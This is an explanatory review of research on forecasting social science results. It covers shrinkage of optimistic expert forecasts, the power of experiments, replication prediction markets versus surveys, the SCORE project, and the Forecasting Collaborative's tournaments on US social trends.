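If forecasters reliably exaggerate, a researcher can correct for it. DellaVigna and Vivalt construct what they call optimal forecasts, which apply shrinkage and give more weight to forecasters with a good record. The simplest form of shrinkage is a regression on earlier studies. Let $\bar F$ be the average forecast in those studies and $\bar\theta$ the average effect. For a new treatment with forecast $F$, the corrected forecast is

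$$\hat\theta = \bar\theta + b\,(F - \bar F), \qquad b = r\,\frac{\sigma_\theta}{\sigma_F}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between effects and forecasts, and $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_F$ are their respective standard deviations across studies. The formula replaces the forecasters' average with the true average and reduces the differences between forecasts to the extent that they are exaggerated or unreliable.

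Suppose forecasts in earlier studies averaged 0.20 SD and effects averaged 0.10 SD. Forecasts and effects each varied across studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, and their correlation was 0.5, so the slope from regressing effects on forecasts is $b = 0.5$. If forecasters predict an effect of 0.30 SD for a new program, the corrected forecast is $0.10 + 0.5 \times (0.30 - 0.20) = 0.15$ SD, half of what they predicted.

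The same numbers show how forecasts can lose to a naive baseline and still be worth having. Over many studies of this kind, the typical errors (the square roots of the mean squared errors) would be:

| Method | Typical error (SD) |
|---|---|
| The forecasters' average, as given | 0.141 |
| Always "no effect" | 0.141 |
| Always the past average effect, 0.10 | 0.100 |
| The forecasters' average, after shrinkage | 0.087 |

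The unadjusted forecasts are no more accurate than predicting no effect every time, and less accurate than predicting the past average. After shrinkage, they are more accurate than both baselines. Comparing unadjusted forecasts with a baseline can therefore be unfair to forecasters whose only fault is a consistent bias, if earlier studies have measured that bias. Estimating it from the results under test would use the answers to correct the forecasts.

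Past results are themselves a rough guide. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, went back to a collection of 635 evaluations of development programs, such as cash transfers. For each of 47 combinations of a program and an outcome, Vivalt removed one paper at a time and predicted its result from the others by meta-analysis, a weighted average of their estimates. The median error was 0.093 SD and the mean error 0.170, so a minority of predictions missed badly. In a newer sample of 36 papers, covering many kinds of intervention, always guessing zero had a typical error of 0.29 SD. Guessing the average effect in the other papers reduced it only to 0.27. (Language models did better than either rule.)

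Part of any such error belongs to the experiment. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect $\tau$ will miss the published estimate $\hat\tau$, because the estimate comes from a limited number of people. If the forecast $f$ is independent of that sampling error, then

$$E\left[(f-\hat\tau)^2\right] = (f-\tau)^2 + \text{SE}^2$$

where SE is the estimate's standard error. A forecast that misses the truth by 0.05 SD in a study with a standard error of 0.08 has an expected squared error of $0.0025 + 0.0064 = 0.0089$, nearly three quarters of which is noise in the study. Vivalt therefore also reports errors after subtracting the squared standard error. Anyone who compares forecasters across small and large studies should do the same.

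Shrinkage helps only if the forecasts need it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested it on probabilities for groups of related yes-or-no questions, moving each probability towards the average for its group:

$$\hat p_i = (1-\lambda)\,p_i + \lambda\,\bar p$$

For example, with $\lambda = 0.25$, a forecast of 80% in a group that averages 40% becomes 70%. In those tests the Brier score hardly improved, and moving the forecasts towards zero worked about equally well. A correction that suits optimistic forecasts of treatment effects may not improve other kinds of forecasts.

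### What optimism costs an experiment

Before a trial, researchers have to guess the effect in order to choose the sample size. They want enough statistical power, which is the probability that the study will detect an effect of a given size. For two groups of equal size, the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

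where $\delta$ is the effect in standard deviations. A team that believes the forecast of 0.30 SD from the example will recruit about 175 people per group. If the true effect is 0.15 SD, the study has a power of only 29%, and the team will probably report that it found nothing. The corrected forecast would have led it to recruit about 700 per group, which restores the power to 80%.

Even 700 is too few if the team wants an 80% chance of success overall. The corrected forecast still has a typical error of 0.087 SD, and a true effect smaller than forecast lowers the chance of success more than a larger one raises it. If the true effect is normally distributed around 0.15 with that spread, the chance of a significant positive result is about 67%. A careful team would therefore calculate its power over the whole range of plausible effects.

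Forecasts can also raise power without extra participants, by helping a team choose what to test. Suppose a team has 1,200 participants and four candidate treatments. Testing all four against a control group leaves 240 people per group, which gives about 59% power to detect an effect of 0.20 SD. Dropping the two treatments with the lowest forecasts leaves 400 per group and raises the power to about 81%. The team gains further if the treatments it keeps are the ones with larger effects. But if the forecasters were wrong about the treatments it dropped, the team loses out and won't discover the mistake, because it never tests them.

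DellaVigna and Vivalt also present designing experiments as a main use of their optimal forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform similarly advises researchers to average even a small group of forecasts, shrink the result towards a realistic benchmark, and give more weight to forecasters who have been accurate before.

### Choosing between policies

A government that can afford only one of several policies needs to identify the best one, or at least a good one, but doesn't need to know exactly how well each would work. Evans and colleagues, whose meta-analysis covers more than 3,000 outcomes, also consider this use of forecasts. Optimism matters less for this purpose, because raising every forecast by the same amount doesn't change which policy looks best.

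The correlation $r$ between forecasts and effects gives a rough idea of how useful the forecasts are. If both are normally distributed, the chance that the treatment with the higher forecast in a random pair is really the better one is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, like tossing a coin. The 0.77 from the key-pressing study gives 78%. The mistakes mostly involve pairs that are close together, where choosing wrongly makes little difference. Under the same assumption, always picking the treatment with the highest forecast improves on a random choice, on average, by a fraction $r$ of what perfect knowledge would achieve. With a correlation of 0.77 that would be 77%, which is impressive for a survey that takes a few minutes.

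Experts' forecasts are not always accurate. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programs to encourage exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. A megastudy is an experiment that tests many interventions at once on the same population and outcome. Of the programs, 45% significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most effective program offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Milkman and colleagues also asked outside judges, including professors of public health and practitioners of applied behavioral science, to forecast the results. The judges failed to predict which programs would work best.

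Why did experts do so much better with key presses than with gym visits? The gym programs were more alike, since teams of scientists had designed all of them to achieve the same thing, so there was less to predict. Noise also matters more when the true differences are small. If the true effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\theta$ and each estimate has a standard error of SE, then a forecaster whose forecasts have a correlation of $r$ with the true effects will see, on average, a correlation of about

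$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\text{SE}^2}}$$

with the estimates. If the standard error is as large as the spread of true effects, even a perfect forecaster reaches only 0.71. That could explain a low correlation, but it can't turn a good set of forecasts into a useless one unless the programs barely differed. And choosing among similar, sensible programs is the choice that policymakers often face. Nobody needs a forecast to tell them that a cash bonus beats a polite request.

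### When the forecast replaces zero

When Evans and colleagues test a result against the mean forecast instead of zero, they can't tell a surprising result from a poor forecast. Shrinkage gives a partial answer to this problem. Suppose a study estimates an effect of 0.12 SD with a standard error of 0.04, and that forecasters had predicted 0.30, as in the earlier example:

| Null hypothesis | Value (SD) | $t$ |
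|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 3.0 |
| Mean forecast | 0.30 | −4.5 |
| Mean forecast after shrinkage | 0.15 | −0.75 |

The program clearly works, but clearly less well than the forecasters expected. Someone who knew how much forecasters usually exaggerate would have expected roughly this result, so the study could correct a common belief without surprising a well-informed reader. The right test depends on whether the researcher wants to claim that colleagues were mistaken or that nobody could have predicted the result from what was already known.

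### Telling forecasters about a failed pilot

Ahrenshop and colleagues, in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether disappointing evidence would make experts' forecasts less optimistic. They asked PhD students, faculty members and policy practitioners to forecast a field trial's effects and compliance, meaning how many participants would take up the treatment. They randomly varied the order of these questions, since thinking about low take-up first might lead people to expect smaller effects. They also told a random group of forecasters that a pilot of the trial had found no effect.

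Neither change noticeably lowered the forecasts. The forecasters overestimated the treatment effects whether or not they knew about the pilot, and those who considered themselves experts in the subject were particularly unlikely to lower their forecasts in response to its discouraging results.

It may be reasonable to give a small pilot little weight, but not zero weight. Suppose a forecaster expects an effect of 0.20 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for their uncertainty. They then learn that a pilot estimated an effect of 0 with a standard error of $s$. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives a new forecast of

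$$0.20 \times \frac{1/0.10^2}{1/0.10^2 + 1/s^2}$$

The forecast should fall to about 0.14 after a noisy pilot with $s = 0.15$, and to 0.04 after a precise one with $s = 0.05$. A forecaster could justify staying at 0.20 only by arguing that the pilot was too small or too different from the main trial to be informative. Specialists are better placed to make that argument, which might partly excuse their reluctance to revise their forecasts, but in this case the optimists were wrong about the full trial too.

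In earlier work, Vivalt and colleagues found that people change their minds too much after imprecise findings and too little after precise ones. It may therefore be safer to correct for optimism by shrinking forecasts afterwards than to rely on forecasters to do so themselves.

### Which studies, which results and which experts?

Researchers choose whether to post their projects on the platform, so the 100 projects there aren't a random sample of social science. If researchers post mainly when they expect a surprising or null result, forecasters will appear less accurate on the platform than they would across all experiments.

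The platform's organizers have tried to widen the range of projects. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post a study once the journal has accepted the study's plan, and the Russell Sage Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation invite new grant holders to post theirs. Studies posted this way are less likely to have been selected for their results. The organizers also offered prizes of up to $10,000 for outstanding use of forecasts, which may attract projects that make a good story.

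A third of the projects had no results when DellaVigna and Vivalt analyzed them. Some trials take years, and there is no obvious reason for slow trials to have unusually large or small effects. But researchers also abandon studies that find nothing. Suppose forecasts average 0.20 SD across 100 projects and the effects in the 66 finished ones average 0.10 SD, so forecasters seem to predict twice the true effect. If the effects in the other 34 averaged zero, the overall average would be 0.066 SD, and the forecasts would be about three times too large. Missing results could therefore make forecasters look less optimistic than they are, while selective posting could make them look more optimistic.

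The forecasters also select themselves. Two thirds of the experts DellaVigna and Pope invited completed their survey, compared with about a quarter of those invited to forecast the benefits study. Each person on the platform made about 11 forecasts on average, but that average mixes one-time visitors with panel members, who take most of the surveys. The first panel had more than 90 academic researchers, and new surveys soon attracted over 60 predictions each. A paid panel with a good record is an advantage when a researcher is planning a trial, but a drawback when the aim is to show that a result overturns what a field believes. The panel's forecasts may be more accurate than those of people in that field, which would lead the researcher to underestimate how much the result will surprise the field.

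## Do prediction markets on scientific results work better than surveys?

Prediction markets have forecast replications slightly better than surveys of the same people, though part of the advantage depends on how researchers measure accuracy. A replication repeats a published study with new participants to see whether the result holds up. Forecasters can look at the original result first, which may make replications easier to predict than new experiments.

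### How a market turns bets into a probability

The proposal that scientists should bet on disputed claims goes back to *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990). Hanson worried that academic institutions reward popularity more than being right. In a market, a scientist with an unpopular but correct view could profit from it, and everyone else could see the current consensus in the price. Funders could also pay to have a question answered without choosing who should work on it or how. Most of the journal version, *Could gambling save science?* (1995), addresses possible problems with the idea.

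Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) quotes an account of how the first replication market began. The economist Anna Dreber was in a bar discussing a psychology study that seemed cute but probably untrue, and she wondered how accurate such instincts were. Thomas Pfeiffer, who was with her, brought up Hanson's paper.

In a replication market, a contract pays one token if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. The organizers give every participant tokens to trade and later convert the winnings into money. Someone who thinks a study has an 80% chance of replicating should buy at 0.60 tokens, for an expected profit of 0.20 tokens per contract. Buying pushes the price up.

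With only a few dozen traders, a buyer could wait a long time for a seller. The organizers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and to sell. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, give the formula for the price when a winning contract pays 100 points:

$$p = 100 \times \frac{e^{s/b}}{e^{s/b}+1}$$

Here $s$ is the number of contracts the program has sold minus the number it has bought, and $b$ determines how many contracts it takes to move the price. Viganola and colleagues set $b$ to 50, and the price started at 50 points. A trader who wanted to raise it to 70 had to buy about 42 contracts for 2,554 points, roughly a quarter of the 10,000 points each trader received. If the event happened, the contracts would pay 4,236 points, for a profit of 1,682. In general, a trader who moves the probability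 from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns $100\,b\,\ln(p_1/p_0)$ if the event happens, so the profit is proportional to the information gain over the previous price.

The price equals the traders' average belief only under certain conditions. Evans and colleagues note that traders have to be neutral about risk, because cautious people stop buying before the price reaches what they believe. Limited budgets can also move the price away from the average. Suppose five people with equal amounts of money trade with one another and bet all they can. Four of them give a study a 60% chance of replicating and the fifth gives it 10%, so the average belief is 50%. The price will settle at 60%, because the fifth person runs out of money before pushing it lower.

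### Markets and surveys of the same people

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts made alongside four large replication projects. Dreber and colleagues ran the earliest of these markets in 2012 and 2014 and published the results in 2015. In each project, researchers received the original papers and the replication plans, estimated in a survey how likely each study was to replicate, and then traded for up to two weeks. Gordon and colleagues used survey answers only from people who also traded, so that differences in who chose each method wouldn't distort the comparison. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for classic psychology studies that students at the University of Hong Kong replicated.

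| Replication project | Findings | Share that replicated | Average market price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 75% | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 18 | 16 |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 63% | 18 | 18 |
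| Hong Kong replications | 28 | 57% | 70% | 18 | 18 |

A forecast counts as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. In the first four projects, the markets predicted 75 of 103 findings correctly (73%) and the surveys predicted 68 (66%), a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). With the Hong Kong studies added, the totals are 93 of 131 for the markets and 86 for the surveys.

Market prices also correlate slightly better with outcomes than survey means do. Evans and colleagues pooled the replication forecasts in their own collection of papers and found correlations of 0.54 for prices and 0.47 for survey means. Gordon and colleagues found 0.58 and 0.56. Prices and survey means also correlated closely with each other (0.85), so the two methods mostly capture the same information.

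The markets do best on average absolute error. Gordon and colleagues found an average error of 0.384 for market prices and 0.423 for survey means, a statistically significant difference. But absolute error rewards exaggerated confidence, and the prices were further from 50% than the survey means were. When Gordon and colleagues rounded each survey answer to a yes or no and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39, almost the same as the market's, even though the rounding added no new information.

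The gap is smaller on the Brier score, which doesn't reward exaggeration. Gordon (2019), a conference poster on the same four projects, reports 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys, where always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The Hong Kong scores were 0.22 and 0.24. So the markets are probably a little better, but Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt whether the improvement is worth the cost of running them. They also note that the survey always came first, and people might answer it less carefully if they weren't about to trade on the same questions. They recommend randomizing the order to test this.

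A market may not need to run for two weeks. Gordon and colleagues estimated that 65% of the eventual reduction in error happened in the first hour of trading and 90% within the first week.

Prediction markets and surveys both overestimated how many findings would replicate. In the four pooled projects, the average market price implied a 63% chance of replication and the average survey forecast was 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The markets were right about 28 of the 31 findings they predicted would fail to replicate, but only 47 of the 72 they predicted would replicate. Some of the findings that unexpectedly failed may still be real effects that the replications missed. Two of the projects chose sample sizes that gave about 90% power to detect an effect as large as the original study reported, but only 37% power if the true effect is half that size.

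### Betting on new hypotheses

Viganola and colleagues ran a prediction market in which traders had no original result to look at. A team in the Next Generation Social Science program, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, planned to have thousands of people play an online game to test theories about how competition and uncertainty affect a group's motivation to innovate. Before the game began, 39 people, mostly academics, answered a survey and then traded on 22 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times as likely under it as under a specified alternative.

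The data supported only 6 of the 22 hypotheses (27%), while the average market price was 58% and the average survey forecast was 54%. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.31 for the market and 0.14 for the survey, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The mean Brier score, calculated from the forecasts that Viganola and colleagues list, was 0.27 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every hypothesis would have scored.

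But with 22 hypotheses, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.65, which includes the 0.58 from the replication markets. Using average prices from the second half of the trading period instead of final prices raises the correlation to 0.48. The study therefore gives good evidence that the traders were too optimistic, but only weak evidence that they couldn't tell better hypotheses from worse ones. Viganola and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which survey forecasts of new studies' effect sizes correlated at 0.71 with the results, so new experiments aren't always hard to predict.

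### How much does the original p-value give away?

When the first replication markets appeared, Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that only an experiment can show whether a hypothesis is true, and that few of the people betting would have run one. This objection is too strong for replications, because somebody has already run an experiment and the traders can read the paper. They can see how many people took part and how large the effect was, and judge whether the claim was plausible to begin with. But the traders may then add little to what a simple rule could get from the same paper.

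The most useful clue is the original study's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Suppose one in ten tested hypotheses is true and studies have 80% power. A result in the predicted direction with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05 is then about 13 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, which raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 60%. A result in that direction with a p-value below 0.005 is about 200 times as likely if the hypothesis is true, which raises the probability from 10% to 96%.

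In the pooled replications, Gordon and colleagues similarly found that 74% of the findings with an original p-value of at most 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the others. According to the blog Replication Index, predicting that only findings at or below that threshold will replicate gets 74 of the 103 right. That is one fewer than the markets and six more than the surveys, at no cost. Viganola and colleagues suggest that the lack of a clue like the original p-value may be one reason their traders did so badly.

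The traders seemed to know something that the rule missed. In a regression reported by Replication Index, the market price and the p-value rule each helped predict the outcome even when the other was included. But the rule only sorts p-values into high and low, while traders could see that 0.0001 is much stronger evidence than 0.004. Some of the traders' apparent extra knowledge may just come from using the exact p-value.

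A statistical model can use more of the information in a paper. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained one on earlier replications. Useful features included the original sample size, the effect size, and whether the claim concerned the effect of a single variable or an interaction between two. They registered the model's predictions for the Social Science Replication Project before the replications took place. The model got 71% of them right, or about 15 of the 21, while the market and the survey each got 18. People did better than the model in this project, though by only three studies.

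### Three thousand papers

DARPA later funded a much larger effort, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), whose teams published their main results in 2026. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared two ways of collecting human forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team, Replication Markets, used paid surveys and prediction markets. The other, repliCATS, held structured small-group discussions of each claim and then combined participants' individual forecasts mathematically.

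Only 37 replications were available to check these forecasts. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, a difference of about two studies. Both had a median AUROC of 0.76, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen finding that replicated a higher probability than one that didn't (0.5 is guessing). So trading had no clear advantage over discussion. Although the forecasts covered 3,000 papers, that large number adds little evidence about accuracy because so few of the papers have an outcome.

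Whether a study replicated is debatable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers for SCORE, which found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims. Across thirteen measures of success, the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found in simulations that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication are often not enough to tell whether the replication succeeded. A forecaster can therefore be right about the effect but wrong about the recorded outcome, or the reverse.

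SCORE also tested whether machines could predict replication more cheaply. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems built to predict the experts' judgments. The systems matched the general distribution of those judgments moderately well, but they couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) compared markets of people, of machines and of both on 30 SCORE claims. According to a review on PREreview, prices in the machine-only markets all fell between about 0.62 and 0.76, so these markets predicted that every claim would replicate. Mixed markets had the smallest errors in sociology and political science, and human-only markets did best in psychology.

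A public contest has since produced better results. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes three rounds in which teams submitted automated forecasts and the organizers checked whether the forecasts' Brier scores beat the 0.25 baseline.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, lowest-rated fifth of claims | Replication rate, highest-rated fifth |
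|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | about 4 points below the highest-rated | about 4 points above the lowest-rated |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 29% | 61% |

The comparison makes the teams look somewhat better than they should, because the organizers used each team's best-scoring model. The median AUROC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, after teams received the first round's outcomes to train on, according to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The claims in both rounds came from SCORE. The third round was small, and its claims came from a project on health behavior, where 46% replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds. Forecasts of success became too confident. The models could still rank the new claims fairly well, but a model tuned to one set of studies may need recalibrating before its probabilities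 can be trusted on another.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* puts the standard for practical use at a Brier score consistently below 0.20. The human markets that Gordon pooled narrowly meet this standard, at 0.192, although they forecast different studies. On the SCORE claims, the preprint reports that the best second-round models matched or beat earlier efforts, depending on the set of claims used for comparison.

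## Did social scientists beat simple models when they forecast social change?

Forecasters can predict a social trend from its past values alone. The Forecasting Collaborative's two tournaments tested whether knowing about psychology or politics improves on that. Such knowledge added little in the first tournament and somewhat more in the second. Teams of social scientists beat all three naive baselines for only one of 12 US trends in May 2020, and for five in November.

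### Twelve trends and 39 months of data

The psychologist Igor Grossmann founded the Collaborative in 2020, as the coronavirus spread through the United States. The organizers chose trends that had monthly data and that psychologists' theories linked to disease or isolation:

- Six measures of bias came from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take psychological tests. They covered bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and the association of men with careers and women with family. Each had an explicit version (what people say when asked) and an implicit one (how fast they sort words or faces into paired categories).
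- Three measures of well-being came from the language of Twitter posts: life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion.
- Three political measures came from polls: support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and polarization, defined as the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president.

For the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts, each with 12 monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. Teams averaged 1.6 members, and each team chose which trends to forecast, typically about four. They received the data from January 2017 to March 2020 and could use any method. The organizers offered co-authorship and a public ranking, but no money for accuracy.

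Six months later, the organizers showed the teams how their forecasts had fared, gave them the data up to September 2020, and invited them to revise their forecasts for November to April. They also let in 34 new teams. This second tournament included 120 teams and 546 forecasts. The original teams had revised only about half of their forecasts, and judging by the published counts, roughly 180 of the 546 were probably unchanged forecasts from May. If so, the November results understate how well people forecast with the newer data.

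For comparison, the organizers paid members of the US public £3.65 each to fill in the same kind of spreadsheet on 2 and 3 June 2020. After removing incomplete and careless answers, they kept 1,467 forecasts from 802 people.

### How often did the scientists beat the baselines?

The table gives the scientists' average mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in the first tournament and the baselines they beat in each tournament. "All three" means their error was significantly lower than the error of each baseline (the historical mean, the random walk and the linear trend). "Average only" means it was significantly lower than the average error of the three baselines, but not lower than every one of their individual errors.

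| Trend | Scientists' MASE, May | Baselines beaten, May | Baselines beaten, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender–career bias, explicit | 1.04 | All three | None |
| Positive emotion | 1.22 | None | Average only |
| Gender–career bias, implicit | 1.37 | Average only | All three |
| Polarization | 1.92 | Average only | None |
| Anti-Asian bias, implicit | 2.19 | None | All three |
| Support for Democrats | 3.05 | None | None |
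| Anti-Asian bias, explicit | 3.41 | None | All three |
| Life satisfaction | 3.69 | None | Average only |
| Negative emotion | 3.75 | None | None |
| Anti-Black bias, explicit | 4.68 | None | All three |
| Support for Republicans | 5.30 | None | None |
| Anti-Black bias, implicit | 5.92 | None | All three |

"None" means the scientists passed neither test, though they may have beaten one or two of the baselines. They beat every baseline for one trend in the first round and five in the second, and beat the average baseline for three and then seven. In November, they did worst on polarization, where their error was about twice that of the linear trend.

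The Collaborative also compared the scientists with forecasting specialists in the M4 competition, who predicted 100,000 time series on subjects from tourism to wages. The median M4 team had a MASE of 1.76, and the scientists did significantly worse than this on seven trends in May and five in November. But M4's series ended before the pandemic, so its forecasters had an easier task.

### How strict should the test be?

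Suppose the three baselines have errors of 1, 2 and 6 for some trend, which average 3. A team with an error of 2.5 beats that average but is less accurate than two of the three baselines. In the supplement to *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (the accepted manuscript of the Collaborative's paper), Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues defend the strict test of beating every baseline by comparing it to nuclear safety, where a reactor that passes its tests on average may still melt down.

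The analogy doesn't quite fit because the strict test in effect compares the scientists with the best rule in hindsight. A policymaker who wanted a simple forecast in May 2020 would have had to choose a rule without knowing which would turn out best. On the more lenient test, the baselines' average error in November was 1.43 times the scientists' (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.62). The Collaborative calls this difference small, but it means the scientists' error was 30% lower than the baselines', a skill score of 0.30.

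However, the baselines were noisier than the simple rules they stand for, which flatters the scientists. A plain random-walk forecast repeats the last observed value. The Collaborative instead drew past monthly changes at random, added them up to make a path, and averaged the errors of 10,000 such paths. Suppose a trend really is a random walk, with monthly changes that average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. After $h$ months, the errors have these variances:

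$$\text{last value repeated: } h\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{simulated path: } h\sigma^2 + h\sigma^2 = 2h\sigma^2$$

The simulated path typically moves as far from the last value as the real trend does, but independently of it, so its typical error is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times the error from repeating the last value. Someone who repeated the last value would therefore score about 1.4 against this baseline without knowing any social science.

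How much this matters depends on the trend. The supplement compares the simulated historical mean with a plain one for the first tournament, and for ten trends the two had almost the same error. The trends had mostly moved so far that a little extra noise made no difference. The exceptions were life satisfaction and explicit gender–career bias:

| Trend | Scientists' MASE | Simulated historical mean | Plain historical mean |
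|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 3.69 | 2.71 | 1.36 |
| Gender–career bias, explicit | 1.04 | 1.46 | 1.20 |

The plain average of past values had less than half the scientists' error on life satisfaction. In May, the scientists beat every baseline only on explicit gender–career bias, and their lead over the plain average there might be too small to be statistically significant.

### Scientists and the public

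The scientists were significantly more accurate than the lay forecasters for four trends: life satisfaction, polarization, and both versions of gender–career bias. These differences were large, between 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other eight trends.

Whether the scientists did better overall depends on the statistical model. The Collaborative's main analysis, which lets the scientists' advantage vary from trend to trend, found no overall difference (p = 0.35). Grossmann and colleagues also report a simpler model that assumes the same advantage for every trend. In that model the scientists did clearly better (p < 0.001), although being a scientist explained only 1.3% of the variance in accuracy. The estimates favored the scientists for 11 of the 12 trends, all except negative emotion. That looks more like a small general advantage than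 none. However, the Collaborative's Bayesian analysis found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction, and substantial evidence of no difference for eight trends. The results of such an analysis depend partly on how large a difference the analyst expected beforehand.

The timing may have helped the lay forecasters slightly. George Floyd died on 25 May, and protests against racism spread across the country in the following days. The lay forecasters answered a week later, after some of the scientists had submitted their forecasts.

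Another limitation is that the Collaborative's analysis compared individual forecasts and did not test the accuracy of the scientists' average forecast. In the key-pressing study, the average forecast had much smaller errors than a typical expert's. The Collaborative did plot smoothed averages for the scientists and the public. The scientists' curve was closer to the truth for five trends, the public's for one, and the two overlapped for the other six.

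Some accounts of the tournaments make claims that the data don't support. UCLA Anderson Review reports that forecasts in the second tournament, in November, were less accurate than the average lay forecast for eight of 12 topics. But the organizers surveyed the public only in June, so no such comparison exists for that tournament.

### The best teams

According to the Collaborative's paper, a linear regression had less error than even the top five forecasts about half of the time. According to the supplement, this is the share of trends, not forecasts, for which the regression beat at least one of the five best teams. That happened for six trends in May and three in November. The random walk never beat any of the top five.

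The organizers could identify the top five teams only after the results came in, so we would expect those teams to beat a fixed rule partly through luck. A line still beat some of them for half of the trends in May, which is more informative than their successes. Only one team won the same trend in both tournaments.

### Why the forecasts improved by November

The average error was lower in the second tournament, where the November forecasts covered six months instead of twelve. The shorter period does not readily explain the difference, because errors in the first tournament were larger for the first six months (average MASE 3.16) than for the last six (2.59). Many trends moved sharply when the pandemic began and then started to return to their old levels. Teams had tended to predict little change from the January to March 2020 values, so they missed the sharp movements and did better once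 these had partly reversed.

To isolate the value of new data, the Collaborative compared the earlier and later forecasts that returning teams made for the same six months. Their MASE fell from 2.54 to 1.99. Feedback and practice don't seem to have contributed much. Teams that revised their forecasts improved on their May versions by 0.80 standard deviations, but new teams, who had no earlier mistakes to learn from, were just as accurate. The reason for revising, whether new data, a theory or outside events, didn't matter either.

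Even the better forecasts rarely predicted when a trend would rise or fall. Grossmann and colleagues calculated the correlation between each forecast's monthly values and the actual ones. It averaged 0.05 for the scientists and 0.06 for the public in the first tournament, and 0.07 for the scientists in the second. A forecaster can have a low MASE by getting the general level right without predicting any of the rises or falls.

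They also checked whether the scientists' forecasts were wrong because the scientists had misjudged the pandemic. Some teams had included forecasts of cases or deaths in their models. Those with more accurate pandemic forecasts were not significantly better at forecasting social trends.

### What went with accuracy?

Using past data made the most difference to accuracy. Roughly half of the teams based their forecasts on historical data, sometimes combined with theory, and the others relied only on theory or intuition. Forecasts based only on theory or intuition made up 42% of those in the first tournament. Whether a forecast used data explained about 10% of the variance in accuracy in the first tournament and 8% in the second. In the first, forecasts that used data beat the public's by 0.39 standard deviations, while those without data were not significantly better than the public's.

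However, forecasts that used data were significantly more accurate for only three trends in the first tournament and two in the second. For positive and negative emotion, forecasts based on theory or intuition had about 23% less error in the first tournament, though this difference could be due to chance.

The Collaborative then pooled both tournaments and tested 14 features of the teams and their methods together. Three were statistically significant. The analysis measures error on a logarithmic scale, so its coefficients translate into percentages:

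| Feature | Difference in error | Share of variance explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member had published on the topic | 23% lower | 0.7% | 0.003 |
| A member had entered an earlier forecasting tournament | 30% lower | 1.0% | 0.049 |
| More complex statistical model, per step | 15% higher | 1.0% | 0.021 |

Although a 30% lower error is useful, tournament experience explained only 1% of the variance because few teams had it and errors varied enormously for other reasons, above all the choice of trend. The whole model explained 31% of the variance, and everything apart from the trend accounted for only about 4%. The result may also be luck, since with 14 features we would expect at least one to pass the 5% threshold by chance more often than not, and tournament experience only just passed it.

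The finding about publications differs from the one on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where expertise in a study's field did not make forecasts more accurate. But the publication effect is too small to make much of the contrast. Forecasters' confidence did not predict accuracy in either setting, and among the Collaborative's teams, neither did self-rated expertise. The Collaborative's abstract also reports that interdisciplinary teams were more accurate, but that effect is not statistically significant in the regression table.

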